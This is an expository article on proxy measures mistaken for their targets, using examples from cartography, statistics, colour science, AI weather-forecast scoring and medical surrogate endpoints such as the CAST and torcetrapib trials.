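# Proxy measures mistaken for the targets they represent in science and AI evaluation

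## What a proxy keeps and what it leaves out

A proxy measure is a quantity or picture that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly or take in whole. Doctors running a drug trial may record heart rhythm instead of deaths, which take years to count. Biologists draw two-dimensional plots of data with thousands of dimensions. AI companies report scores on fixed sets of test questions, and researchers studying the inside of a neural network (the kind of program behind most current AI) describe its computation as a list of labelled features. Each of these proxies is useful for some purposes, but people have at times mistaken each one for its target and drawn conclusions it could not support.

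The *target* is what one wants to know about, such as a patient's survival, an AI system's ability to write working software, or the size of a continent. The *proxy* is the simpler measure or representation used in its place. The *discarded structure* is every way targets can differ without changing the proxy.

We can treat the proxy as a function f that takes any target x and returns something simpler, f(x). If two different targets x and x' have f(x) = f(x'), someone who has only the proxy can't tell which one produced it. Whatever distinguishes x from x' is part of the discarded structure. For example, suppose f counts the correct answers on a ten-question test. A mark of 7 fits 120 different patterns of right and wrong answers, because there are 120 ways to choose the three questions a pupil got wrong. Two pupils can both score 7 even if one made all three mistakes in geometry and the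 other made them throughout the test.

A proxy keeps the answer to a question when all targets with the same proxy value share that answer. For example, a mark of 7 out of 10 is enough to tell that the pupil got more than half the test right, since that is true of all 120 patterns of right and wrong answers that give this mark, but it is not enough to tell whether the pupil can do geometry. So it makes little sense to call a proxy accurate or inaccurate without saying which question it is meant to answer.

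The function leaves out noise, which is common in real measurements. A pupil who scores 7 today might score 6 tomorrow. Noise is a separate problem from the information the score leaves out. Averaging repeated measurements usually reduces noise, but recounting the same answer sheet gives 7 every time and recovers none of the missing information.

### The Mercator map

In 1569 the Flemish cartographer Gerardus Mercator published a world map whose title described it as corrected for the use of sailors. The easiest course to steer is one of constant compass bearing, which usually traces a spiral on a globe. On Mercator's map every such course is a straight line, so a navigator can draw a line between two ports with a ruler and read off the bearing.

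The map does this by stretching. Meridians, the north–south lines, meet at the poles of a globe but run parallel on the map. On a globe of radius R, the circle of latitude at φ degrees from the equator has length 2πR cos φ. The map draws it as long as the equator, 2πR, which stretches it east–west by a factor of 1/cos φ. Stretching in only one direction would change the angle of every diagonal course, so the map also spaces the latitudes further apart towards the poles, to stretch north–south by the same factor. Because the stretch is equal in both directions, a small square stays square and angles are preserved. Adding up the stretch from the equator to latitude φ gives that latitude's height on the map, R ln tan(45° + φ/2), which grows without limit towards the poles. Mercator never explained how he arrived at his spacing. Edward Wright, an English mathematician, published the first accurate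 tables for it in 1599.

The Mercator map distorts size. Relative to the equator, it draws lengths at latitude φ too long by a factor of 1/cos φ and areas too large by the square of that factor. At 10 degrees the two factors are about 1.02 and 1.03, too small to notice. At 60 degrees, roughly the latitude of Oslo, they are 2 and 4, and at 72 degrees, near the middle of Greenland, they are 3.2 and 10.5. Africa has about 14 times the area of Greenland, yet Global Issues' *UN tells the world* (2026) points out that the two can look roughly comparable on a Mercator map. The area factor at 72 degrees accounts for most of this, since dividing the true ratio of 14 by 10.5 gives a ratio on the map of about 1.3.

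A Mercator map gives every point on the globe except the poles its own point on the paper, and a reader who knows the latitude can undo the stretch by multiplying any short measured length by cos φ. Information is lost when someone reads sizes straight off the paper. The proxy is then the printed area, which can be the same for countries of very different sizes. A country at 60 degrees north, for example, covers as much paper as a country four times its size on the equator. To identify a proxy, then, one has to say what its user reads from it.

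No flat map of the globe can keep every distance, because of a theorem about curvature that Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, and its Gaussian curvature at a point is the product of the largest and smallest amounts. This equals 1/R² everywhere on a sphere of radius R and zero everywhere on a plane. Gauss showed that one can calculate it from lengths and angles measured within the surface, without knowing how the surface sits in space. A flat map that kept every distance would therefore need the same curvature as the globe, which is impossible because a plane's curvature is zero.

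Two lengths are enough to see the mismatch. The distance from the North Pole to the equator is about 10,000 km in every direction, and the equator is about 40,000 km long. On flat paper, a circle with a radius of 10,000 km has a circumference of nearly 63,000 km. A map centred on the pole that gets the radius right must get the circle wrong. (A cylinder, by contrast, has zero curvature, which is why a label peels off a tin without tearing.)

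Gauss's theorem also limits which properties a map can combine. Snyder (1987), in *Map Projections*, a manual for the US Geological Survey, notes that no map can be both equal-area and conformal (preserving angles at each point). A conformal map must stretch equally in all directions at each point, by some factor k, so areas there grow by k². To preserve areas too, k must be 1 everywhere. The map would then preserve all distances, which the theorem rules out.

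Snyder leaves the cartographer to choose between showing one characteristic accurately at the expense of others and settling for a compromise. A coin laid anywhere on an equal-area map covers the same amount of ground. The gnomonic projection shows the shortest routes between points as straight lines. In his view, there is no single best projection, and for small regions the choice may hardly matter. Damp air can expand map paper by more than 1 percent, a larger error than the difference between common projections on a detailed local map. Every projection has a range, meaning the cases and questions for which there is evidence that it can stand in for the globe.

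The recent argument over Mercator's map is about what the projection keeps and what it leaves out. On 4 September 2026 the United Nations General Assembly voted 164 to 1, with six abstentions, to encourage governments, schools and technology companies to use equal-area maps when relative size matters. Togo's foreign minister, who introduced the text, said it did not condemn any projection and called Mercator's usefulness for navigation undeniable, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript. The United States objected to the politics of the resolution, and Ukraine objected to the borders on certain maps that use the recommended projection, but neither disputed the geometry. In CBS News' *UN votes to endorse new map projection that shows Africa's size*, Mark Monmonier, a geographer at Syracuse University, said of Mercator's map that outside navigation "there is no point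 in using it".

That claim is too strong, except perhaps for maps of the whole world. Many online street maps use a variant of Mercator's projection because it stretches an area of a few streets almost evenly and keeps the angles of corners true. A growing number of perception studies have also failed to find that the map gives people false beliefs about size, so this effect is less certain than the debate assumed.

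### Anscombe's quartet

A reader can use latitude to correct the distortion in a Mercator map, but usually can't recover the data from a statistical summary. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets, each with eleven (x, y) pairs, that have almost the same summary statistics but look very different when plotted. In his introduction, which Cherry's *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets* reproduces, he complained that textbooks and computer programs paid too little attention to graphs. Statisticians picked up the notion that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough".

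In the summary, the mean is the average, and the variance measures how widely values spread around it. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The fitted line minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between it and the points. r-causal, a project that publishes datasets for teaching statistics, lists the shared values: x has mean 9 and variance 11, y has mean 7.5 and variance 4.125, the correlation is 0.816, and the fitted line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The line accounts for 67 percent of the variance in y.

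Only five of these figures are independent: the two means, the two variances and the correlation. The slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.816 × √(4.125/11), or about 0.5. The line always passes through the two means, so the intercept is 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. The R² of 0.67 is the square of the correlation. Eleven pairs make 22 numbers, so fixing five quantities leaves 17 degrees of freedom. Infinitely many datasets therefore share any one such summary, and Anscombe chose four that are easy to tell apart when plotted.

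Three of them use the same x values. Here they are in order of x, from the figures that Futility Closet (2021) and many textbooks reprint:

| x | y, set I | y, set II | y, set III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 |
| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 |
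| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 |

Set I is what most people would picture from the summary, a loose scatter of points that trends upwards. Set II is a smooth curve. Each step in y is about 0.25 smaller than the one before, as in a parabola, and the values fall after x = 11. In set III, ten of the points lie almost perfectly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and the point at x = 13 is more than 4 units above that line. The fitted line, with a slope of 0.5, is too steep for the ten points and still passes well below the eleventh.

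In Set IV, ten points have x = 8, and the last has x = 19 and y = 12.50. The y values of the ten average 7, and the fitted line runs from that average to the last point. The slope depends entirely on that last point, because without it x would not vary and no slope could be calculated.

The usual statistical checks do not distinguish the sets either. In regression output from Duke University, the line accounts for a share of 0.6663 of the variance in one set and 0.6667 in another. The p-value for the slope (the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if x and y were unrelated, on the test's assumptions) is about 0.002 in both. An analyst who saw only this output would have no reason to suspect that one set was a curve or that the line in another depended on a single point.

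The summary still gives some things correctly, such as the total of the y values, which is 7.5 × 11 = 82.5 for all four sets, give or take rounding. But it does not show whether a straight line is a sensible description of the data. At x = 20, the fitted line gives 13, whereas the parabola of set II, if it continued, would give about −1.

### Why loss alone is no fault

A proxy that discarded nothing would leave its user with the original problem, so the quartet and the Mercator map don't show that summaries and flat maps should be abandoned. A reader can take in eleven pairs of numbers on a scatterplot, but someone has to average, count or sample eleven million pairs before anybody can think about them. Snyder makes the same point about the globe, which has none of the distortion of a flat map. Its scale is too small for most purposes, it is awkward to use, and a ruler does not work on it.

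Leaving out information can also make a proxy more useful. A mark out of ten lets a teacher compare pupils who made different mistakes. Mercator's map lets sailors plot a course with a ruler because it preserves angles, which it could not do if it also preserved areas. Alfred Korzybski, who introduced the phrase "a map is not the territory" in 1931, went on to say, in words quoted far less often, that a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness".

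Every useful proxy loses something, so showing that a proxy does is not enough to criticise it. A critic also has to name a question that someone is using the proxy to answer, and show that targets with the same proxy value have different answers to it. Printed area on a Mercator map fails in this way for anyone comparing Greenland with Africa, and the fitted line fails for anyone predicting from set II. Both errors are cases of substitution, which means drawing conclusions about the target from the proxy alone, without regard to the proxy's range.

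## The range within which a proxy can stand in for its target

Substitution is an error about a proxy's range. Each use of a proxy involves a target x, the conditions c under which someone measures it, and a question q they want to answer. The use succeeds if the answer they read from the proxy is close enough to the true one, given how much harm a mistake would do. The range is the set of combinations (x, c, q) for which there is evidence that the use succeeds. A proxy may keep working far outside its range, but anyone who relies on it there does so without evidence.

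Suppose a manufacturer has tested a bathroom scale on a hard floor with loads of up to 150 kg. The scale can be used outside its tested range in three ways. Weighing a 200 kg man introduces *new values*, which are cases larger, rarer or harder than those tested. Putting the scale on a thick carpet introduces *new conditions*, as would a change of population, instrument or period. Someone who uses the reading to judge body fat is asking a *new question*. The manufacturer could handle the first two by running more tests and adjusting the scale. More tests would not help with body fat, because a sprinter and an office worker can both weigh 85 kg but have different amounts of fat.

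### Small and large differences in colour

Paint makers and printers need to know whether two colours look close enough to pass as the same. In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted a colour space for this, CIELAB, which gives every colour three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them:

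ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

A later formula, CIEDE2000, adjusts this distance according to where the two colours lie. David Brainard's 2022 commentary *Proximity matters*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, notes that the CIE designed the space to predict small differences, but researchers have widely adopted it for large ones. He considers this use reasonable given what colour scientists know, but "not secure".

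The extension to large differences assumes that small ones add up. If colour B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This holds in flat space and in the curved spaces called Riemannian, which colour scientists have used since the nineteenth century. The American colour scientist Deane Judd suspected that it fails for colour vision, where a large difference looks smaller than the sum of its parts. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) writes this effect, known as diminishing returns, as Δ(A,B) + Δ(B,C) > Δ(A,C).

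In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory published an experiment in which people recruited online saw three greys in a row and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. The two differences ranged from 0 to 30 units of L*, and one always exceeded the other by 2.5, 5 or 10 units. *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception* (Stark, Turton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment used 320 such triads, with at most 70 shown to any one person and between 200 and 350 answers to each.

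The researchers then compared two models of how people choose. In the additive model, each grey x has a position g(x) on a scale of perceived lightness, and people compare the two distances along that scale, with some random error. The other model passes each distance through a curve f before the comparison. If f flattens out, large distances shrink. For example, if f turns a distance of 10 into 8 and a distance of 20 into 13, two steps of 10 add up to 16, while a single jump of 20 looks like only 13. People can also tell a distance of 5 from one of 10 more easily than a distance of 25 from one of 30. Stretching the lightness scale can't easily reproduce these effects, because the middle grey varied between triads, so the same stretch of greys could be part of a small difference in one triad and a large one in another.

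The model with the extra curve predicted answers substantially better, and the curve did flatten. Brainard finds the test compelling but raises two caveats. Bujack and colleagues assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys, a plausible assumption that they did not check. They also pooled everyone's answers, so the pattern might conceivably hold for the group without holding for every person in it.

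Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with a calibrated screen and analysed the answers of 33 students. A baseline that took L* at face value predicted 63.0 percent of choices, the additive model 65.1 percent and the model with the extra curve 66.4 percent. The gain from the extra curve has a p-value of 0.061, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The laboratory result agrees with the online one but would be modest evidence on its own. Because it relies on pooled answers, it does not resolve Brainard's question about individuals.

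There is now evidence against repairing the geometry with a single damping function that shortens long distances, which Bujack had suggested might work in a Los Alamos National Laboratory press release. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), Stark, Turton and Bujack ran the same kind of test with 755 people on two lines of colours of equal lightness, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. Large differences shrank by different amounts on the two lines, and a curve fitted to one line predicted choices on the other less well. A correction would have to depend on where the colours lie as well as on how far apart they are.

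This affects the colour scales that scientists use in plots, such as a temperature map that runs from blue to red. *Evaluating the Perceptual Uniformity of Color Sequences for Feature Discrimination* (Ware, Turton and colleagues, 2017) describes perceptual uniformity as one of the most commonly cited requirements of a good scale, meaning that equal steps in the data should look equally large. Designers check this between neighbouring colours. *Color Maker* (2024) takes the CIEDE2000 distance from each colour to the next and divides the standard deviation of these distances by their mean, so a perfectly even scale scores zero.

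The formula suits small colour differences, and the check applies it only to neighbouring colours, which differ slightly. But readers of the plot also compare colours that are far apart. On an even scale, a gap of 60 degrees contains six times as many steps as a gap of 10. If large differences look smaller than the sum of their steps, as the experiments suggest, the 60-degree gap will look less than six times as big, and someone who judges by eye will underrate big contrasts relative to small ones. The order of the colours is unaffected, and readers can easily avoid the error by looking up the numbers in the colour key. The error also does not discredit every use of the older Riemannian geometry. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) still assesses colour scales with a Riemannian metric, but applies it to changes from one point of an image to the next.

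Plots can also differ from the conditions under which the colour-difference formulas were developed. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) points out that the formulas come from experiments in which people compared large, isolated patches of colour. The eye resolves fine detail much less well when the colours differ only in hue than when they differ in lightness, so two colours that are easy to tell apart as patches may blur together as thin lines, even though ΔE is the same.

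### A weather score and a wind farm

AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learned to forecast from ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Developers often score their models against ERA5 too. The centre reconstructs the weather for each hour by running a physical weather model and correcting it towards observations, a method called reanalysis. Where observations are sparse, much of the result comes from the physical model. ERA5 is therefore a proxy for the weather, and a forecast can score better by reproducing ERA5's errors.

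ERA5 covers the whole globe for every hour without gaps, which no network of instruments does, so it suits comparisons of how well models capture the broad state of the atmosphere. But a wind farm operator might use the model with the best score to predict tomorrow's output.

A test in which every forecast starts from ERA5 gives little evidence about how a weather model performs from the rougher starting point available in daily use. ERA5 appears about five days after the weather it describes, and the fully checked version follows two to three months later, but a forecast for tomorrow has to start from whatever observations have arrived by today.

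The score also doesn't measure what the operator needs to know. ERA5 divides the globe into cells about 31 km wide. Even the largest offshore turbines have rotors only about 250 m across, so more than a hundred would fit side by side along one edge of a cell. A cell with a value of 8 m/s can contain both a ridge with a wind of 10 m/s and a valley with a wind of 6 m/s. The power in wind grows with the cube of its speed, because faster air carries more energy and more of it passes through the rotor each second. The wind on the ridge therefore has almost twice the power of an 8 m/s wind, and the wind in the valley has less than half.

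Height is another mismatch, because ERA5 provides winds at 10 m and 100 m above the ground, but many modern turbines have their hubs above 120 m. The operator has to estimate the wind there, either from the layers of the physical model or by a rule of thumb. One common rule, that wind speed is proportional to the seventh root of height, gives 6 percent more wind at 150 m than at 100 m, and therefore 19 percent more power. On a calm night over land, the exponent in this rule can double from 1/7 to 2/7, and the extra power is then 42 percent.

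Equal errors in a wind speed forecast can lead to different errors in the predicted output of a turbine. A turbine produces nothing below 3 or 4 m/s. Its output then rises with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches its maximum, and stays there until the turbine shuts down at around 25 m/s to prevent damage. Suppose a turbine reaches its maximum at 12 m/s. If the forecast is 8 m/s and the wind turns out to be 9, the operator expects 30 percent of maximum output and gets 42 percent. If the forecast is 14 and the wind is 15, the operator expects full output and gets it. If the forecast is 24.5 and the wind is 25.5, the operator expects full output and gets none. All three forecasts have the same squared error in wind speed.

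Many papers then average such errors over the whole planet, 71 percent of which is ocean, so a model's average error could fall even if its errors grew at every wind farm.

The models with the best scores may still be good at forecasting wind power. Errors at single turbines partly cancel across a large fleet, and a model that predicts the broad weather better may well forecast better at a given farm. But the score alone cannot show whether it does, and outsiders have trouble checking because there is no widely adopted benchmark for the output of individual farms and operators tend to keep their turbine records private.

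### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) argues against judging a model only by how accurately and completely it represents its target. Scientists usually know from the outset that some of a model's assumptions are false, so a good fit with observations can't confirm the model as a whole. Users who think it can may trust other results that the fit doesn't support. In her view, scientists can test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

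She defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given context if using it there would very likely achieve the purpose. The context includes the users, their method and the circumstances. Accuracy alone is not enough, because very accurate equations can still be too complicated for their users to find an explanation in them. A false assumption that amplifies errors in the starting data may ruin a forecast under one method of estimating those data but do no harm under another.

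Adequacy concerns what would happen if people used the model, whereas range concerns the evidence they have about it. Parker describes how to collect that evidence, using wind turbines as one example. An evaluator can test directly whether a model predicts the turbines' output accurately enough by comparing its predictions with the real output in a sample of ordinary uses. The evidence is stronger if the sample is large and random, and weaker if the cases were unusually easy. For the wind farm's operator, a global ERA5 score is only an indirect test, and its value depends on how similar the task it scores is to predicting the turbines' output.

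*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave less weight to some of the latest climate models, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool of evaluation when one group produces data and another uses them. ERA5 is also produced by one group and used by others, and its producers cannot test it for every purpose its users will find. They can, however, publish what they did test, so that a wind farm's operator can see that nobody has checked the data for the use they have in mind.

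### Useful falsehoods

Parker allows that a false model may be good enough. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, makes the stronger claim that falsehoods can contribute directly to understanding. She is writing about idealisations, which are assumptions that scientists make without regard to whether they are true, often knowing them to be false. According to a review of her book *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, an idealisation represents its target as having a property it lacks, whereas an abstraction only omits some of the target's features.

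The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. It treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, which is true of no gas. Van der Waals's equation corrects for both assumptions with two constants, a for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in 25 litres, the ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation both give a pressure of about 1 bar, differing by less than half a percent. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40. Gas this dense is outside the range in which the simpler law can stand in for van der Waals's equation.

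Potochnik argues that the ideal gas law is more than an approximation to the better equation. By ignoring the constants a and b, which differ from gas to gas, the law brings out a pattern that nearly all gases share. Someone who wants to know why the pressure rises in a can of hairspray left in a hot car needs that pattern, and the extra terms would obscure it. Currie (2018), in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, replies that she underestimates the importance of highly particular knowledge. An engineer filling a cylinder with carbon dioxide needs the right pressure for that gas at that density, not just the general pattern.

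Her own proposed criterion, which allows for the engineer, is that a false assumption is acceptable when its departure from the truth is insignificant given its role and the purpose of the representation. Biologists often assume an infinite population in order to study natural selection without genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. On the standard model, drift in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene changes a variant's frequency p by a random amount with variance p(1 − p)/(2N) in each generation. If p is one half, the typical change is 5 percentage points with 50 individuals and zero with infinitely many. The assumption therefore helps biologists isolate the effect of selection but is useless for studying drift, even though it is equally false in both cases.

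### Whether anyone can know a range in advance

A sceptic may object that people discover the range of a proxy only when it fails, which is too late to help them. Researchers used CIELAB for large colour differences for decades before anyone had strong evidence against doing so. Parker, in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists limited observations of the target among the reasons why it is hard to reach confident conclusions about models. Sometimes waiting for a failure would be too dangerous. In one of her examples, scientists want to know whether a model can predict how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a nuclear reactor. They can test the model on other materials released elsewhere, but if those places have simple terrain and the reactor site does not, success there only weakly supports the model's predictions for the reactor.

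Some limits, though, can be known from how a proxy was built, because it leaves out what the question is about. Parker's example is a climate model with a "slab" ocean, which has no internal currents. Even before the model is run, it is clear that it cannot show how ocean currents respond to greenhouse gases. Similarly, a model that assumes an infinite population cannot show genetic drift, and one that gives a cell a single wind speed cannot distinguish a ridge from a valley. A proxy's construction can also show where to expect errors. The ideal gas law ignores the space that molecules take up. For carbon dioxide, van der Waals's b, which corrects for this space, amounts to 0.2 percent of a volume of 25 litres but 9 percent of half a litre.

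Such arguments apply to a proxy used by itself. An operator with years of records from a ridge can learn that it is usually windier than the rest of its grid cell and correct the forecast. The records add information missing from the cell's value, but only about the usual difference, so the corrected forecast will still miss an hour when the ridge is unexpectedly calm. Knowing how a proxy was built is also more useful for ruling out uses than for confirming them. A climate model with a detailed ocean may still get the currents wrong, and only tests can show whether it does.

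The objection is strongest when the way a proxy was built doesn't show where it will fail, as with colour. Researchers could not tell from the CIELAB formula that large colour differences look smaller than the sum of their parts, and had to learn this from experiments. But a proxy's range extends only as far as the evidence for it, and the developers of a formula know which cases they fitted it to. A researcher who used CIELAB for large differences in 1980 could not have known how far wrong it would be, but could have known that its designers had fitted it to small differences and that Judd had already suggested these might not add up to large ones.

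## Why a proxy that predicts its target may not change with it

Much of the evidence for medical proxies comes from watching people without treating them. Researchers measure a marker such as cholesterol or heart rhythm in thousands of people, wait some years, and find that those with bad readings die sooner. This shows that the marker predicts the outcome, but not that improving the marker will improve the outcome. Yellow fingers, for example, predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so bleaching the fingers wouldn't lower the risk.

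A surrogate endpoint is a marker measured in a drug trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as death or a heart attack. It is a reliable substitute only if the outcome changes when the drug changes the marker. Evidence from untreated people alone can't establish this, because the marker may not predict the outcome in people who take the drug. To find out, researchers have to give the drug to people chosen at random and record both their markers and their outcomes.

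### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

People who survive a heart attack often have premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. This reasoning was plausible because many sudden deaths after a heart attack begin with a chaotic rhythm in the lower chambers, which a premature beat can set off. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed premature beats well, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

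The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this at 27 centres in June 1987. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient openly to find one that worked. By March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and the premature beats of 1,727 had responded to treatment. Only these responders entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo without telling patients or doctors which.

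After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is 7.7 percent against 3.0 percent, or one extra death for about every 22 patients treated. In April 1989 the trial's safety board saw these figures "to its surprise", as the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* puts it, and the investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* summarises, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Most of the excess came from arrhythmia, the very cause of death that the drugs were supposed to prevent:

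| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, in a trial that became CAST-II. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. The investigators stopped this trial early too.

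*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that doctors' existing records of more than 3,000 patients on encainide and flecainide gave no sign of the danger. A death after a heart attack is easy to blame on the heart attack, so the extra deaths were hard to see without a placebo group. Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who didn't could easily have made the drugs look protective, because patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress were safer to begin with. Across both trials, these patients had about a third fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia than the others, even after adjustment for other differences.

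According to the preliminary CAST report, it was unknown whether the results applied to kinds of patient the trial had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors have since extended the results to several other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Raising "good" cholesterol

HDL cholesterol is known as the "good" kind because people with low levels have more heart disease. Torcetrapib raises it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to others, including LDL, the "bad" kind. To test whether this prevents heart attacks, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, 2007) randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib.

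After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72.1 percent and their LDL had fallen by 24.9 percent, both large improvements. But Pfizer halted the trial in December 2006 after an interim count found 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without, according to MDedge. Patients on torcetrapib were dying at 1.58 times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 1.58, 95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.25. The absolute harm was smaller than in CAST. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports an increase in mortality of 0.4 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 250 patients over a median of 550 days.

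Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Barter and colleagues took this as evidence of an effect unrelated to CETP, though they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't be the whole explanation, because they would have had to cancel the large benefits expected from both cholesterol changes and then cause harm as well. This assumes that raising HDL would have brought a large benefit, which was the point in doubt. The review has better evidence from dalcetrapib, a related drug that did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. So torcetrapib may have failed both because raising HDL in this way did little good and because the drug did harm by some other route.

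HDL is still useful for prediction. Doctors enter it into formulas that estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack, and these formulas can work even if raising HDL with a drug doesn't lower that risk.

### The surrogate paradox

A drug can improve a marker that goes with better outcomes and still make patients worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and a small example shows how it arises. Let Y be the outcome, with higher values better, and S the marker. Z is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for patients on placebo. Suppose that

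Y = 2S − 3Z

and that the drug raises every patient's marker by 1. Here are three patients whose markers would be 1, 2 and 3 without it:

| Patient | Marker on placebo | Outcome on placebo | Marker on drug | Outcome on drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The drug raises the marker by 1 point but lowers every patient's outcome by 1 point. Within each arm, though, the marker predicts the outcome perfectly, and each extra point on the marker goes with two extra points on the outcome. Someone who knew only this relationship and the drug's effect on the marker would expect patients to gain 2 points.

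Suppose the drug changes the marker by a, each unit of marker changes the outcome by b, and the drug changes the outcome by c through other routes. The total effect is ab + c, which here is 1 × 2 − 3 = −1. A trial that measures only the marker gives a but no information about c, and a high correlation between marker and outcome doesn't provide it either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox remains possible even if the marker causes better outcomes.

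A marker that doesn't affect the outcome can produce almost the same equation. Suppose a hidden trait U determines the outcome, Y = 2U, and the marker equals that trait plus the drug's effect on it, S = U + Z. Replacing U with S − Z gives Y = 2S − 2Z. The drug has no effect on the outcome, but this equation makes it look as if the drug does 2 points of good through the marker and 2 points of harm by another route. Data on the drug, the marker and the outcome can't distinguish the two explanations.

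Cardiologists now face a similar puzzle with pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest, according to CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol*. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) describes a trial of more than 8,300 patients in which levels after a year were 64 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233 nmol/L on placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3 percent of the pelacarsen group and 12.1 percent of the placebo group had a major cardiovascular event.

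Lipoprotein(a) may only be a sign of something else that causes heart attacks. Cardiologists who spoke to NPR for *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) also suggested that patients may need treatment earlier or for longer, or that the drug may help only people with higher levels. Among trial patients who started at 90 mg/dL or more, the event rate was 12.3 percent in both groups, which is some evidence against the last idea. The trial can't show whether earlier treatment would work, because all its patients already had cardiovascular disease.

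*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher marker levels must go with better outcomes in each arm, the drug must shift marker levels upwards, and patients on the drug must do at least as well as patients on placebo who have the same marker level. The worked example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because at a marker level of 2 the outcome is 4 on placebo and only 1 on the drug.

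### Prentice's criterion

These conditions protect only the direction of the effect. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had asked for something stricter. He defined a surrogate as a response for which a test of whether the treatment has any effect is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To make this usable, he required that once we know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about their outcome. For an outcome measured once, this is

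P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

where the vertical bar means "given". The marker must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). Prentice wrote the criterion for events that happen over time, such as deaths:

λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

Here λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, and S(t) is the history of the marker up to then. In the worked example, the criterion would require the coefficient of Z to be zero instead of −3. The drug could then affect the outcome only by changing the marker.

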